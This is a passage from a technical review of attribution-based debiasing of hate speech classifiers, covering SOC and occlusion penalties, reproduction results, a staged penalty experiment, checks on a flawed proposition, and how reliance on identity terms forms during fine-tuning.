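| SOC, 1.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

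After training on Gab, plain BERT flagged 22% of the news articles. The strong SOC penalty reduced this to 10%, about the same as word removal, but with an F1 on Gab 3.2 points higher. Given the variation between runs, the F1 difference is probably real. The rise in F1 from 67.9 to 69.5 with the weak SOC penalty could easily be chance. After training on Stormfront, plain BERT already flagged few articles, so the penalties had less to correct, and word removal made almost no difference.

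SOC has a modest advantage over plain occlusion. At similar news accuracy, its F1 was 2.5 points higher on Gab and 1.2 points higher on Stormfront. Occlusion lost precision rather than recall, possibly because the classifier became less able to use the target of an attack and so flagged more hostile posts that did not attack a protected group. The strong SOC penalty also lowered precision, but by less.

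Testing classifiers on the forum they were not trained on gave mixed results. With the strong SOC penalty, F1 rose from 53.8 to 56.8 for classifiers trained on Stormfront and tested on Gab. For those trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, it fell from 42.8 to 39.2, about the same as the 39.1 for word removal.

### The reproduction and a later test

In 2021 the *Reproducibility Report* repeated the experiments with the original code. It has no results for the strong SOC penalty on Gab or the weak one on Stormfront.

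| Method | Gab recall | Gab F1 | News accuracy (Gab) | Stormfront F1 | News accuracy (Stormfront) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 57.7 | 60.1 | 70.5 | 56.5 | 91.9 |
| Word removal | 56.0 | 57.8 | 84.4 | 55.9 | 93.5 |
| Occlusion, 0.1 | 60.3 | 56.5 | 90.2 | 55.2 | 92.6 |
| SOC, 0.1 | 66.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 | – | – |
| SOC, 1.0 | – | – | – | 56.9 | 90.9 |

All the F1 scores on Gab were 5 to 8 points lower than in the original. The *Reproducibility Report* tested four claims and confirmed two. The SOC penalty brought similar improvements on Stormfront and in the news test, and it reached roughly the published average performance. The report did not confirm the training times, or the claim that SOC's main advantage over word removal on Gab is higher recall.

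The reproduction's figures do not fit these verdicts well. On Gab, SOC had 10.2 points higher recall than word removal, compared with 9.0 in the original, so the claim about recall held up even though the absolute scores were lower. On Stormfront, the SOC penalty lowered news accuracy from 91.9% to 90.9%, whereas the original found a rise of 3 points. The reproduction supports the Gab results better than the Stormfront results, but it is weak evidence for both because its authors say they lacked the time to run the SOC version several times.

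They also added a dataset of tweets, on which F1 rose from 51.6 with plain BERT to 66.4 with SOC and 69.1 with occlusion. Precision rose from 49% to more than 80%. Another difference between the runs seems a more likely cause of these gains than a penalty on a short list of identity terms.

A later experiment by an overlapping group gives better support. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa with an occlusion penalty on half of the Gab data. F1 barely changed, from 37.9 to 38.1. (These values are low partly because they set the threshold to make the false positive and false negative rates equal, which produces many false positives when hate speech is rare.) The gap in false positive rates between posts with identity terms and posts overall fell from 35.6 to 18.7. News accuracy rose from 68.6% to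 84.1%, and its standard deviation between runs fell from 20 points to 3. But the penalty was not effective against gender bias, which they studied in other tasks, such as predicting occupations from short biographies.

### What a SOC penalty permits

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* argues that a SOC penalty still lets the classifier use the context of identity terms, which would explain why SOC had higher recall than word removal. The argument is partly right, even though SOC averages the effect of context instead of eliminating it.

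In the two-word classifier, let *a* be the identity term's own effect and *b* its interaction with the hostile word. If the hostile word appears in a share *q* of the sampled contexts, the SOC score is *a* + *qb*. With *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the score and therefore the penalty are zero when *a* = −1, even though the interaction is still 2.

| The text contains | Original probability | Probability with *a* = −1 |
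|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| The identity term only | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The hostile word only | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.50 |

A term with a score of zero can still affect the classifier's output, because its effects in hostile and neutral contexts can cancel on average. In the example, the term raises the logit by 1 when the hostile word is present and lowers it by 1 otherwise. "My neighbour is Muslim" now gets a lower probability than a neutral sentence that names no group, so the classifier is treating the term as evidence of harmlessness.

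The hateful text's probability drops to 0.50, but a stronger interaction can restore it. With *b* = 7 and *a* = −3.5, the SOC score is still zero, and the text with both words gets its original probability of 0.92, while the neutral text gets 0.004. A classifier trained with a SOC penalty can therefore still use context fully, but only if it also lowers the scores of neutral texts that name the group.

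The size of this overcorrection depends on the language model that samples the contexts. With *b* = 2, the results are as follows.

| Share of hostile contexts, *q* | Own effect that gives a zero score | Identity term only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.02 | 0.31 |

The penalty removes an identity term's own effect exactly only if the sampler never produces hostile contexts. A sampler trained on a forum where people mostly name a group to attack it would cause the largest overcorrection for that group.

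A lower score does no harm on neutral texts, but it can make the classifier miss an attack such as "Muslims are taking over this town", which contains no openly hostile word. If weaker cues in this text add 1 to the logit, the original classifier gives it a probability of 0.62 and flags it, while the classifier with *a* = −1 gives it 0.12. The same cues without the identity term would give 0.27. The penalty can also create a new difference between groups. "Christian" is not on the Gab list. If the word has no effect on the logit, "My neighbour is Christian" keeps a probability of 0.12, while the same sentence with "Muslim" gets 0.05.

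The news test can't detect this because it counts only false positives, so a lower score on a neutral text can only improve the result. The published improvement in news accuracy would look the same whether the identity term's own effect fell to zero or far below it. Occlusion on harmless texts would distinguish the two cases because it measures that effect directly.

Penalising plain occlusion scores is stricter. These scores are all zero only if *a* = 0 on neutral texts and *a* + *b* = 0 on hostile ones, so the interaction *b* must also be zero. For integrated gradients, the conditions are *a* = 0 and *a* + *b*/2 = 0, which also make *b* zero. In practice, a soft penalty leaves some of the interaction in place.

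The difference between SOC and occlusion is also smaller in training than in theory. The program estimates the SOC score from *K* sampled contexts and then squares the estimate. If the samples are independent, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{\phi}^2] = (a + qb)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)\,b^2}{K}.$$

The second term comes from random variation between the samples, and it penalises the interaction even when the average score is zero. The Gab and Stormfront experiments used *K* = 5 in training. With *a* = −1, *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.5, the expected penalty is then 0.2 before multiplying by the strength. If half of the real texts that name the group are hostile, plain occlusion corresponds to *K* = 1, and the expected penalty is 1. SOC with five samples therefore penalises the interaction one fifth as much as occlusion does.

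This protection covers only hostile words inside the sampling window, which was five words in training. Outside it, the penalty on the interaction is as strong as with occlusion.

The experimental results are consistent with partial protection. Neither SOC penalty lowered recall on Gab, so the classifiers probably still used identity terms in context. But the strong penalty lowered precision, and on Stormfront the Gab-trained classifier did no better than with word removal.

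### Hand-made lists and terms used as insults

Liu and Avci acknowledge that their penalty also suppresses an identity term when the term is the insult, as in "That's so gay". The term's target attribution is zero in every text, so the classifier has to recognise such insults from the other words, and a short comment may not contain any that help.

They also say their hand-made list has the drawbacks of a blacklist, since a developer has to think of every term and the penalty has no direct effect on terms missing from the list. They add that their template test may reflect the biases of the people who wrote it. The SOC paper reports a different limit. Its classifiers became more sensitive to context only to a degree, and still could not reason across sentences. One Gab post reports that critics attacked Donald Trump for insulting several poor countries, and then says that he was telling the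 truth. The second sentence makes the post an attack, but it contains neither an insult nor an identity term.

Some newer methods replace the list with rationales, the words that human annotators mark as their reasons for a label. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, add a term that measures how far the attribution scores differ from the rationales:

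$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i r_i \log \frac{r_i}{e_i}.$$

Here *rᵢ* and *eᵢ* are the shares of the total rationale and the total attribution that fall on word *i*. Words outside the rationale have *rᵢ* = 0, so they affect the term only by taking attribution away from the marked words. The term applies only to abusive texts and has no direct effect on harmless ones. If annotators mark "Muslims" as part of why "I hate Muslims" is abusive, training will raise the attribution of that word, which is the opposite of what a list penalty does. F1 rose from 0.82 to at most 0.84 on English posts and from 0.83 to at most 0.85 on posts that mix Hindi and English. Qureshi and colleagues did not compare false positives between groups, so their results don't show whether the method makes a classifier fairer.

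In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained one of BERT's attention heads to match human rationales on abusive posts, and compared the classifier's fairness with published figures for plain BERT. AUC rose only from 0.709 to 0.718 for separating harmless posts that mention a group from abusive posts that don't, which is the measure most sensitive to false positives. It rose from 0.757 to 0.835 for separating abusive posts that mention a group from harmless posts that don't, so the classifier mainly became better at catching attacks on groups. Within posts that mention a group, AUC fell from 0.762 to 0.714. The attention weights matched the rationales far better than before, but removing the words with the highest attention changed the predictions slightly less than in plain BERT.

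## How does attribution change from one training iteration to the next?

A debiasing penalty can lower the attribution scores of identity terms by the end of training, but the final scores don't show when the classifier began to rely on those terms, or whether the reliance returns once the penalty stops. In *Power of Explanations*, Cai, Wunder and colleagues (2022) tracked the scores while fine-tuning BERT on 22,036 posts from the Gab Hate Corpus, 1,941 of them hateful. Training ran for 3,000 iterations, each one update on one batch of posts, and the penalty applied only from iteration 1,000 to iteration 2,000.

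### How the program finds words to penalise

Cai and colleagues used a program to choose the words during the first 1,000 iterations, rather than starting from a fixed list. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, and computing attribution scores for all of them throughout training would be far too slow. The program therefore starts with the false positive proportion (FPP), which takes much less computation. A word's FPP is the share of texts containing it that are harmless but flagged.

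1. Every 50 iterations, the program records the FPP of each word.
2. It keeps the ten latest records, which cover the last 500 iterations.
3. A word becomes a candidate if its FPP is above 0.65 in at least seven of the ten records.
4. The program computes the candidate's SOC score. If the score is above 0.45, the word joins the list.
5. The word then stays on the list, even if its score falls later.

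A word can't qualify before iteration 350, because collecting the seven records it needs takes that long. About 60 words, roughly 0.2% of the vocabulary, reached the SOC check, and the published list has 32.

The SOC threshold is measured in probability, so a score of 0.45 means that masking the word lowers the probability of hate by 0.45 on average. To vary the context, Cai and colleagues replace random neighbouring words with padding tokens, whereas earlier SOC experiments sampled new words from a language model. Padding avoids the hostile words that a language model may write around a group's name, but it leaves gaps in the texts.

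The FPP threshold is very strict. If *h* is the share of texts containing word *w* that are hateful, then

$$\text{FPP}_w = (1 - h)\,\text{FPR}_w \le 1 - h.$$

If more than 35% of the texts containing a word are hateful, the word can therefore never reach 0.65, even if the classifier flags every harmless one. This makes the filter least able to find the words with the most skewed training data. For example, about 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the program could not have selected that word.

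Cai and colleagues compared their list with what they call the manual list, the 25 terms from *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*.

| List | Words |
|---|---|
| Both (12) | muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, jew, jews, jewish, gay, white, whites, black, blacks |
| Program only (20) | immigrant, immigrants, migrants, african, gender, left, leftist, liberal, liberals, democrats, communist, racist, nazi, corrupt, traitor, slave, terrorist, rap, a swear word and an anti-gay insult |
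| Manual only (13) | woman, women, lesbian, transgender, homosexual, homosexuality, africans, mexican, brown, race, religion, allah, democrat |

The program found "immigrants" and "migrants", which the manual list lacks, but missed every word for women, lesbians and transgender people. Cai and colleagues attribute some of these gaps to low FPPs. They think the classifier misuses words such as "transgender" and "homosexual", but that this mostly leads to correct predictions, which the program ignores by design. The program also missed "race" and "brown", but these had low attribution scores and probably didn't need a penalty.

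Several words that only the program chose, including "terrorist" and "traitor", are reasonable evidence of hostility. Cai and colleagues accept this and call their program a misuse detector, not a bias detector. For example, a classifier that reacts too strongly to "nazi" could block a discussion of history. The program's list is still poorly suited to measuring reliance on identity terms, because its average score mixes group names with political labels and insults.

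### Does high attribution imply a high FPP?

The FPP filter is safe only if no word with a high attribution score has a low FPP. Cai and colleagues try to prove this with their Proposition 1, which states that if a word's average attribution on false positives exceeds a threshold τ, its FPP also exceeds τ. Their argument has three steps, in which *M*(*x*) is the classifier's output and *F_w* is the set of false positives containing the word *w*.

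1. By assumption, masking the word lowers the output on these texts by more than τ on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in F_w}\left[M(x) - M(x_{-w})\right] > \tau.$$

2. A text with a higher expected output is more likely to be flagged, so

$$P(\text{FP} \mid w) > P(\text{FP} \mid w \text{ masked}) + \tau.$$

3. The probability on the right cannot be negative, so *P*(FP | *w*), which is the FPP, exceeds τ.

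The second step doesn't follow, because the average in step 1 covers only texts that the classifier wrongly flagged, while the probabilities in step 2 cover all texts containing the word. Suppose a word appears in 100 texts and causes 5 false positives, each with an attribution of 0.8. Its average attribution on false positives is 0.8, but its FPP is 5/100 = 0.05. With τ = 0.45, the proposition would require an FPP above 0.45.

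Another problem is that a lower output doesn't always change the decision. If masking a word lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.53, the word's attribution is 0.46, but the classifier still flags the text. The proof also assumes that the SOC score equals the effect of masking the word in the original text, but in the two-word classifier from earlier, the score was 2.5 and the effect was 3.5.

A similar statement is true if the average covers all harmless texts containing the word, *H_w*, and attribution measures changes in the decision. Let *d*(*x*) be 1 if the classifier flags a text and 0 otherwise. Then

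$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in H_w}\left[d(x) - d(x_{-w})\right] = \text{FPR}_w - \text{FPR}_{w \text{ masked}} \le \text{FPR}_w.$$

If this average exceeds τ, the word's false positive rate must exceed τ, and its FPP must exceed (1 − *h*)τ. In the example, if all 100 texts are harmless and masking the word corrects all five errors, the average is 0.05, the same as the FPP. A filter based on FPP therefore finds words that often cause errors, but it can miss words that have a large effect in a few texts.

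Cai and colleagues also prove that the converse of Proposition 1 is false, and this proof is correct. If "brotherhood" and "Muslim" always appeared together, they would have the same FPP even if "brotherhood" had no effect on the output. The program therefore needs the SOC check.

A newer method, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), uses a language model to propose patterns that could mislead a classifier, each written as a small test that can be run on any text. For a pattern linked to toxicity, *UNMASK* checks whether the classifier wrongly flags harmless texts more often when they contain the pattern. If so, a language model rewrites some of the texts that contain it to remove the pattern but keep the meaning, and *UNMASK* measures how much the predicted probability of toxicity falls.

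The search produced ten patterns from Civil Comments. Six contained identity terms and together covered six of the benchmark's eight groups, all but men and women. All ten passed the rewriting test when the program removed co-occurring patterns together, and nine passed on BERT when it removed them one at a time. By contrast, the ten single words most strongly associated with toxicity were all insults. The screening step counts errors only among harmless texts, so it doesn't miss a word just because many texts containing it are hateful. But rewriting a text can change more than the pattern being removed, and Ravuru and Srivastava tested finished classifiers. Following a classifier through training would mean repeating the test at many checkpoints (saved copies of the classifier).

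### What happened when the penalty started and stopped

During the middle 1,000 iterations, Cai and colleagues added the squared SOC scores of the listed words to the loss, with a strength of 0.1. Unlike earlier penalties, theirs applied only to texts that the classifier got wrong:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{w \in W} |\hat{y} - y|\, \phi(w)^2.$$

Here *W* is the list, *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the predicted one, so the penalty is zero for a correctly classified text. A classifier can therefore keep using "Muslims" to recognise "I hate Muslims". But the penalty is zero too for a harmless text whose probability rises from 0.12 to 0.38 because of an identity term, since 0.38 is below the threshold. It also applies to hateful texts that the classifier misses, where lowering the score of a word that points towards hate makes the error worse.

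For comparison, they trained other classifiers with the manual list and a constant penalty for all 3,000 iterations.

| Period | Average attribution of listed words | Average FPP of listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Staged: before the penalty | High | Very high |
| Staged: during the penalty | Sharp drop within about 100 iterations, then a slower decline to the level of the constant penalty | Falls |
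| Staged: after the penalty | Partial recovery | Keeps falling, towards 0 |
| Constant penalty | Low throughout | About 0.1 |

The classification loss jumped when the penalty began, then fell as the classifier adapted. After the penalty ended, it fell further, to the lowest level of any training method. The speed of the change suggests that the classifier doesn't need to relearn the task to stop relying on the listed words. Liu and Avci similarly found that two passes through the data with a penalty were enough to remove most of the bias from a trained classifier.

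Attribution and FPP fell together when the penalty began and fluctuated in similar ways from about iteration 1,500. Cai and colleagues treat this as support for their propositions. It does support using FPP, which takes little compute, as a sign of large changes in attribution when the word list stays the same. It can't show that Proposition 1 holds for every word with high attribution, because average attribution and average FPP can move together even if many of those words don't have a high FPP. The penalty also affects both quantities at once, by lowering the attribution scores and changing the predictions.

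The last 1,000 iterations are harder to interpret because attribution rose while FPP fell, possibly because the classifier regained the useful part of its reliance on identity terms. Suppose that, in the two-word classifier, the penalty leaves the identity term with an effect of 0.2 on its own and an interaction of 0.6 with the hostile word, and further training raises the interaction to 2.6.

| | End of penalty | After further training |
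|---|---|---|
| SOC score, hostile word in half the contexts | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Probability, harmless text with the term | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Probability, hateful text with both words | 0.45 | 0.86 |

The attribution score triples, but the harmless text keeps the same probability, and the classifier now flags the hateful text. Such a rebound would be an improvement. But if it had been the main cause, recall should have risen clearly after the penalty ended, and it rose by less than one point on the test posts.

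Memorisation may explain more of the fall in FPP. Cai and colleagues justify FPP on the grounds that it takes little computation, because the predictions are already available during training. This suggests that they calculated it on training posts. With batches of 32, the size used in the earlier Gab experiments, 3,000 iterations would cover these posts about four times, enough for BERT to memorise many of the labels. The test results also support this explanation. The final classifiers wrongly flagged about 6% of all test posts, so it would be odd if the FPP of the most error-prone words were close to zero on new posts.

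### Accuracy at each stage

Cai and colleagues ran each method ten times with different random seeds. For each stage, they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation posts and tested it on 2,755 other posts, 264 of them hateful. The table gives means and standard deviations in percent. The false positive counts are approximate because they come from the mean accuracy and recall.

| Training | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positives |
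|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 3,000 iterations | 88.0 ± 1.2 | 48.6 ± 1.8 | 41.5 ± 3.3 | 59.2 ± 3.1 | 224 |
| Constant penalty, 3,000 iterations | 86.9 ± 1.3 | 44.9 ± 1.3 | 37.9 ± 2.6 | 55.8 ± 4.8 | 246 |
| Staged: before the penalty | 86.3 ± 0.9 | 48.5 ± 1.0 | 38.0 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 3.2 | 290 |
| Staged: during the penalty | 88.9 ± 0.6 | 47.2 ± 1.5 | 43.7 ± 2.3 | 51.7 ± 4.8 | 178 |
| Staged: after the penalty | 89.1 ± 1.4 | 48.0 ± 1.5 | 45.1 ± 5.2 | 52.5 ± 5.4 | 176 |

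Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 90.4%. On F1, the final staged classifiers did about as well as those trained ordinarily, and the difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The constant penalty lowered F1 by 3.7 points, which is large compared with the variation between seeds. It also produced slightly more false positives than ordinary training, although it is meant to reduce them.

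False positives fell from 290 to 176 over the three stages, but not all of this reduction is due to the penalty. The first stage is ordinary training for 1,000 iterations, and continuing ordinary training to 3,000 lowered false positives to 224, more than half of the same reduction. The rest of the reduction came with a drop in recall from 59.2% to 52.5%. Raising the ordinary classifier's decision threshold would also lower both false positives and recall, so these figures alone don't show that the staged classifiers became better at telling harmless posts from hateful ones.

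The staged method's advantage over the constant penalty is also hard to explain, because the two methods penalise different words, at different times and in different texts. The constant penalty also covers texts that the classifier gets right. Cai and colleagues think the staged method's looser restrictions let the classifier find better solutions, but testing this would require changing one factor at a time.

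These F1 scores are much lower than the 67.9 for plain BERT in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, mostly because a smaller share of the posts in this test set is hateful. In the earlier test set, 372 of 1,586 posts (23%) were hateful, compared with 10% here. If the ordinary classifier kept the same recall and false positive rate on a test set with 23% hateful posts, its F1 would be about 63.

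### A penalty in one round of training and none in the next

Jin and colleagues got a different result when they tested whether debiasing carries over to training after a penalty ends. They trained RoBERTa with an occlusion penalty on one half of the Gab data, replaced its final classification layer, and trained it on the other half without a penalty. The table compares this procedure with three alternatives. The gaps are differences in false positive rates on Gab posts and on template sentences.

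| Training | F1 | Gap on Gab | Gap on templates | News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half only, ordinary | 37.9 | 35.6 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| Second half only, penalty | 38.1 | 18.7 | 4.8 | 84.1 |
| Both halves, ordinary | 42.4 | 37.4 | 17.7 | 75.4 |
| Penalty on first half, ordinary on second | 43.8 | 34.3 | 10.0 | 81.4 |

The earlier penalty still helped on the templates and news texts, but on Gab posts the gap was almost as large as without any penalty. Jin and colleagues consider the gap on forum posts less reliable than the other measures because it is based on fewer texts. Still, a difference between 34.3 and 18.7 is too large to dismiss.

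They also tracked attribution to identity terms during the later, ordinary training, and it stayed small throughout. Their explanation is that the penalty reduces both the attribution scores and their gradients with respect to the network's weights. When these gradients are small, the small weight changes made in ordinary training have little immediate effect on the scores.

Keeping the debiased weights fixed did not reliably preserve the benefit of debiasing. When Jin and colleagues moved a debiased classifier from Stormfront to Gab, news accuracy was 84.5% if they trained only the new final layer and 75.3% if they trained the whole network. From Gab to Stormfront, fixing the weights lowered news accuracy from 81.2% to 64.6%. They suggest that a fixed network is less able to learn the new task and so relies on simple, misleading cues.

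The partial recovery that Cai and colleagues saw may have several causes. Their penalty lasted only 1,000 iterations and applied only to misclassified texts, so it may have left larger gradients behind. They also continued training on the same posts, while Jin and colleagues used new ones. In both experiments, attribution does not track errors after the penalty ends. Attribution rises as the FPP falls in Cai and colleagues' experiment, while in Jin and colleagues' it stays low even though the gap on Gab posts is nearly back to its usual size.

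### Effects on words outside the list

Penalising one word can change the scores of others. In the staged experiment, attribution also fell for the 13 words that appear only in the manual list, and words such as "homosexual" and "transgender" lost more than half of their scores without being penalised. Cai and colleagues suggest that the effect spreads through BERT's embeddings. "Muslim" and "muslims" are separate entries in its vocabulary, but their embeddings are similar, so a change in the network that weakens the effect of one will tend to weaken the effect of the other.

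To test this, they raised the thresholds until the list contained only six words: "muslims", "islam", "jews", "communist", "racist" and an anti-gay insult. They then tracked the scores of six words that had no penalty. Score changes for "muslim", "islamic" and "jewish", whose embeddings are close to those of several listed words, correlated strongly with score changes for the listed words. The correlations were weaker for "homosexuality" and "black", which are each moderately similar to one listed word, and for "race", which is not similar to any.

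This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from only six words, and some correlation is inevitable. All the scores come from the same classifier and go through the same sudden change when the penalty starts, so even the scores of unrelated words may fall together. Similar words, such as "islam" and "islamic", also appear in the same posts, where a penalty on one changes how the classifier learns from the other. Comparing these correlations with those for the same pairs of words in training without the penalty would show how much the penalty adds.

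*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* ranks words before and after a constant penalty is applied. "Muhammad" fell by 635 places and "mosques" by 260, although neither is on the list. "Mexican", which is on the list, fell by only 51. Several slurs also fell by more than 100 places, which is undesirable. "Infection" rose by 2,556 places, "accusing" by 2,408 and "poisoned" by 357. The paper takes such rises as a sign that the classifier learned to use the context of identity terms.

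The fall of the 25 penalised words can't by itself explain these rises, because it would lift any other word by at most 25 places. The scores of many other words must have changed too. But the paper shows only the top 20 words before the penalty and the top 20 afterwards. Even if the changes were random, most words in the first list would have fallen and most in the second would have risen. Two ordinary training runs with different seeds might produce a similar table. The fall of "muhammad" and "mosques" is more convincing than the rise of "infection", because their close link to penalised words gives a reason to expect them to fall.

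Liu and Avci's convolutional network shows a different effect because its embeddings started as random numbers. After ordinary training, the ten nearest neighbours of "homosexual" were mostly swear words and insults, but they also included "gay". With the penalty, the neighbours were words such as "scorecard" and "dutchman", and no longer included "gay". Liu and Avci describe the new embeddings as unbiased. But the identity terms may instead have lost most of their meaning for the classifier, because training does little to move a word's embedding in any particular direction if the word can't affect the output. The change does seem to come from the penalty, since giving more weight to comments with identity terms left swear words near "gay".

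Penalising one word can also affect related words, so a penalty can partly cover terms that a list omits. This spread also makes long lists riskier, because each penalised word may affect related words that the classifier was using correctly. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out words with low attribution scores.

### When reliance forms

None of these experiments shows in detail how reliance on identity terms first builds up. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) divided the fine-tuning of Google's language model Gemma-3 on Civil Comments into ten stages and estimated what the final classifier would have been like without each one. The method takes the change that a training step makes to the weights, estimates how later steps enlarge or shrink it, and multiplies the result by the gradient of the behaviour being studied, which here was how well the toxicity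 output predicts whether a comment mentions an identity group.

Eight of the ten stages strengthened this association and two weakened it. When Zhang and colleagues checked these estimates by retraining, the association became weaker if they skipped the three stages with the largest positive effects and stronger if they skipped the two negative ones. This suggests that reliance builds up over most of fine-tuning instead of appearing in a single step. However, comments about identity groups are toxic more often than others, so even an accurate classifier would show some association, and the measure doesn't separate that part from the unfair part. The estimates are also less certain for early stages, because errors can grow with every later step.

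Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attribution directly, using the same 500 texts after every epoch of fine-tuning. He trained two small language models on two tasks, sentiment analysis and deciding whether a sentence answers a question, for five epochs with three seeds each. For each text, he compared the ranking of words by attribution with the ranking one epoch earlier. The drift is one minus the average rank correlation:

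$$D_t = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} \rho\big(E_t(x), E_{t-1}(x)\big),$$

where *P* is the set of texts and *E_t*(*x*) holds the size of each word's attribution after epoch *t*, as a share of the total.

Dhayalkar defines the stabilisation point as the first epoch from which the average drift over two epochs is no higher than the run's median drift. It was epoch 3 in every run, which he takes as evidence that explanations settle early. But the definition almost guarantees this result, because it gives epoch 3 whenever drift keeps falling, whether or not attribution has stabilised. Five epochs give four drift values, *D*₂ to *D*₅. If each is lower than the last, the median is the average of *D*₃ and *D*₄, which is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3.

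His experiment with a planted cue is more informative. He took 80% of the training texts and added to each an artificial word that matched its correct label. He added no such words to the validation texts. On 200 texts with the cue, the planted word's share of attribution peaked near epoch 3, when validation accuracy was within two percentage points of its highest value, so the accuracy curve alone would have given no warning. A comparison with training on unaltered texts would have revealed a problem in some cases, since one model's accuracy at epoch 3 was 83.5% with the cue and 88.1% without it. Identity terms are a much weaker cue than the planted word, so their share of attribution may be harder to distinguish from noise.

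Unfair behaviour can change suddenly too. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) examined checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9b, an open language model, by asking it for the gender of people in short sentences. After about 80,000 steps, the model became better and more confident at answering "male" than "female". Stopping training there would have reduced the difference between the two answers from 0.73 to 0.05 on the paper's measure, but lowered accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. A simpler count of how often the model chose the stereotyped answer showed no visible change at that point. The study covers pretraining and gender, so its results don't apply directly to toxicity classifiers, but they show that checking only the last checkpoint, or only yes-or-no decisions, can hide when a bias appears.

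### What a sound tracking protocol needs

To follow a classifier through training, researchers should score the same held-out texts at every checkpoint. Otherwise, a change in the average score may reflect different texts or memorised labels. Harmless and hateful texts need separate averages, because a rising score can be an improvement on hateful texts but usually isn't on harmless ones. Dhayalkar used a fixed set of texts but did not measure fairness. Cai and colleagues measured errors but reported one average for each list, which can't show whether the partial recovery came from harmless or hateful posts.

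The list of words should also be fixed before the measurements begin. Cai and colleagues selected words because their FPP and attribution were high during the first 1,000 iterations, so both would probably have fallen somewhat afterwards even without a penalty. Their comparison with the constant penalty uses a different list, so the two sets of curves are hard to compare. A better design would follow the same identity terms in every run, together with related words that are not penalized and unrelated words as a control. Each run with a penalty also needs a matching run of ordinary training, with the same seed and checkpoints, to separate the effect of the penalty from the normal effects of more training.

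Cai and colleagues used ten seeds, which is a strength because many experiments in this field use three or five. Their program chooses words separately during training, which they justify partly by arguing that the misused words can differ between seeds, but a single published list doesn't show how much they differ. Curves for each seed would also show whether the partial recovery happened in every run or was large in a few and absent in the rest.

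Attribution alone can't show which checkpoint is fairest. Wang and colleagues tested whether average attribution to identity terms could rank ordinary and debiased classifiers by their individual unfairness. No attribution method consistently did this as well as measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred validation texts. They suspect that debiasing changes the attribution scores themselves, so that scores from different models are no longer comparable. Scores from checkpoints before and after a penalty may not be comparable either. Each checkpoint therefore also needs direct measures of unfair behaviour, such as the false positive rate for each term and the change in output when one group replaces another. In the staged experiment, FPP helped to choose the words and was then the only measure of fairness. The study did not check the result independently with group swaps, template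 sentences or news texts.

This protocol is practical for a model the size of BERT. With 25 identity terms and 100 harmless texts for each, occlusion takes 5,000 classifier runs per checkpoint, or 300,000 in total if a 3,000-iteration run is checked every 50 iterations. SOC with 20 samples takes 20 times as many. Researchers could use occlusion and group swaps at every checkpoint and SOC at only a few, mainly around the iterations where the penalty starts and stops. With 100 texts, a false positive rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so detecting small changes would take more texts per term or an average over several terms.

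## Do debiasing methods that ignore attribution also lower it?

Most debiasing methods don't score the words in a text. They change the training data, how much each text counts in training, or the network's internal representations, and their designers expect this to make the classifier rely less on identity terms. Few experiments check this by measuring attribution before and after debiasing. Liu and Avci did this for two common methods and got opposite results.

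### Loss weighting and placeholders

Liu and Avci compared the two methods with their attribution penalty. One method gives comments with identity terms ten times the weight, and the other replaces all the terms with a single placeholder. The table gives each term's mean integrated gradients score on the test comments.

| Identity term | Ordinary training | Tenfold weight | Placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|
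| gay | 0.272 | 0.353 | −0.006 |
| homosexual | 0.085 | 0.388 | −0.006 |
| queer | 0.071 | 0.280 | −0.006 |
| teenage | 0.030 | −0.020 | −0.006 |
| lesbian | 0.012 | 0.046 | −0.006 |
| Average over the vocabulary | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.004 |

Weighting raised the score of "gay" by about a third and more than quadrupled that of "homosexual". Liu and Avci explain that weighting acts on whole sentences, so nothing in the loss singles out the identity term. Their weights also apply equally to toxic and harmless comments. About 58% of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" are toxic, and that share stays the same if each counts ten times. Errors on these comments now matter more in training, and the word is still a good cue for toxicity.

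Weights could remove the association if they depended on the label. To bring the toxic share of comments containing "gay" down to the overall 9.6%, each harmless one would need a weight *w* that satisfies

$$\frac{0.58}{0.58 + 0.42\,w} = 0.096,$$

which gives about 13. Only about 270 of the 127,820 comments are harmless and contain the word, so a classifier could memorise them instead of learning that the word is harmless.

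On the template sentences, AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.850 with the tenfold weight and rose to 0.930 with the placeholder, so attribution and behaviour changed together in this experiment.

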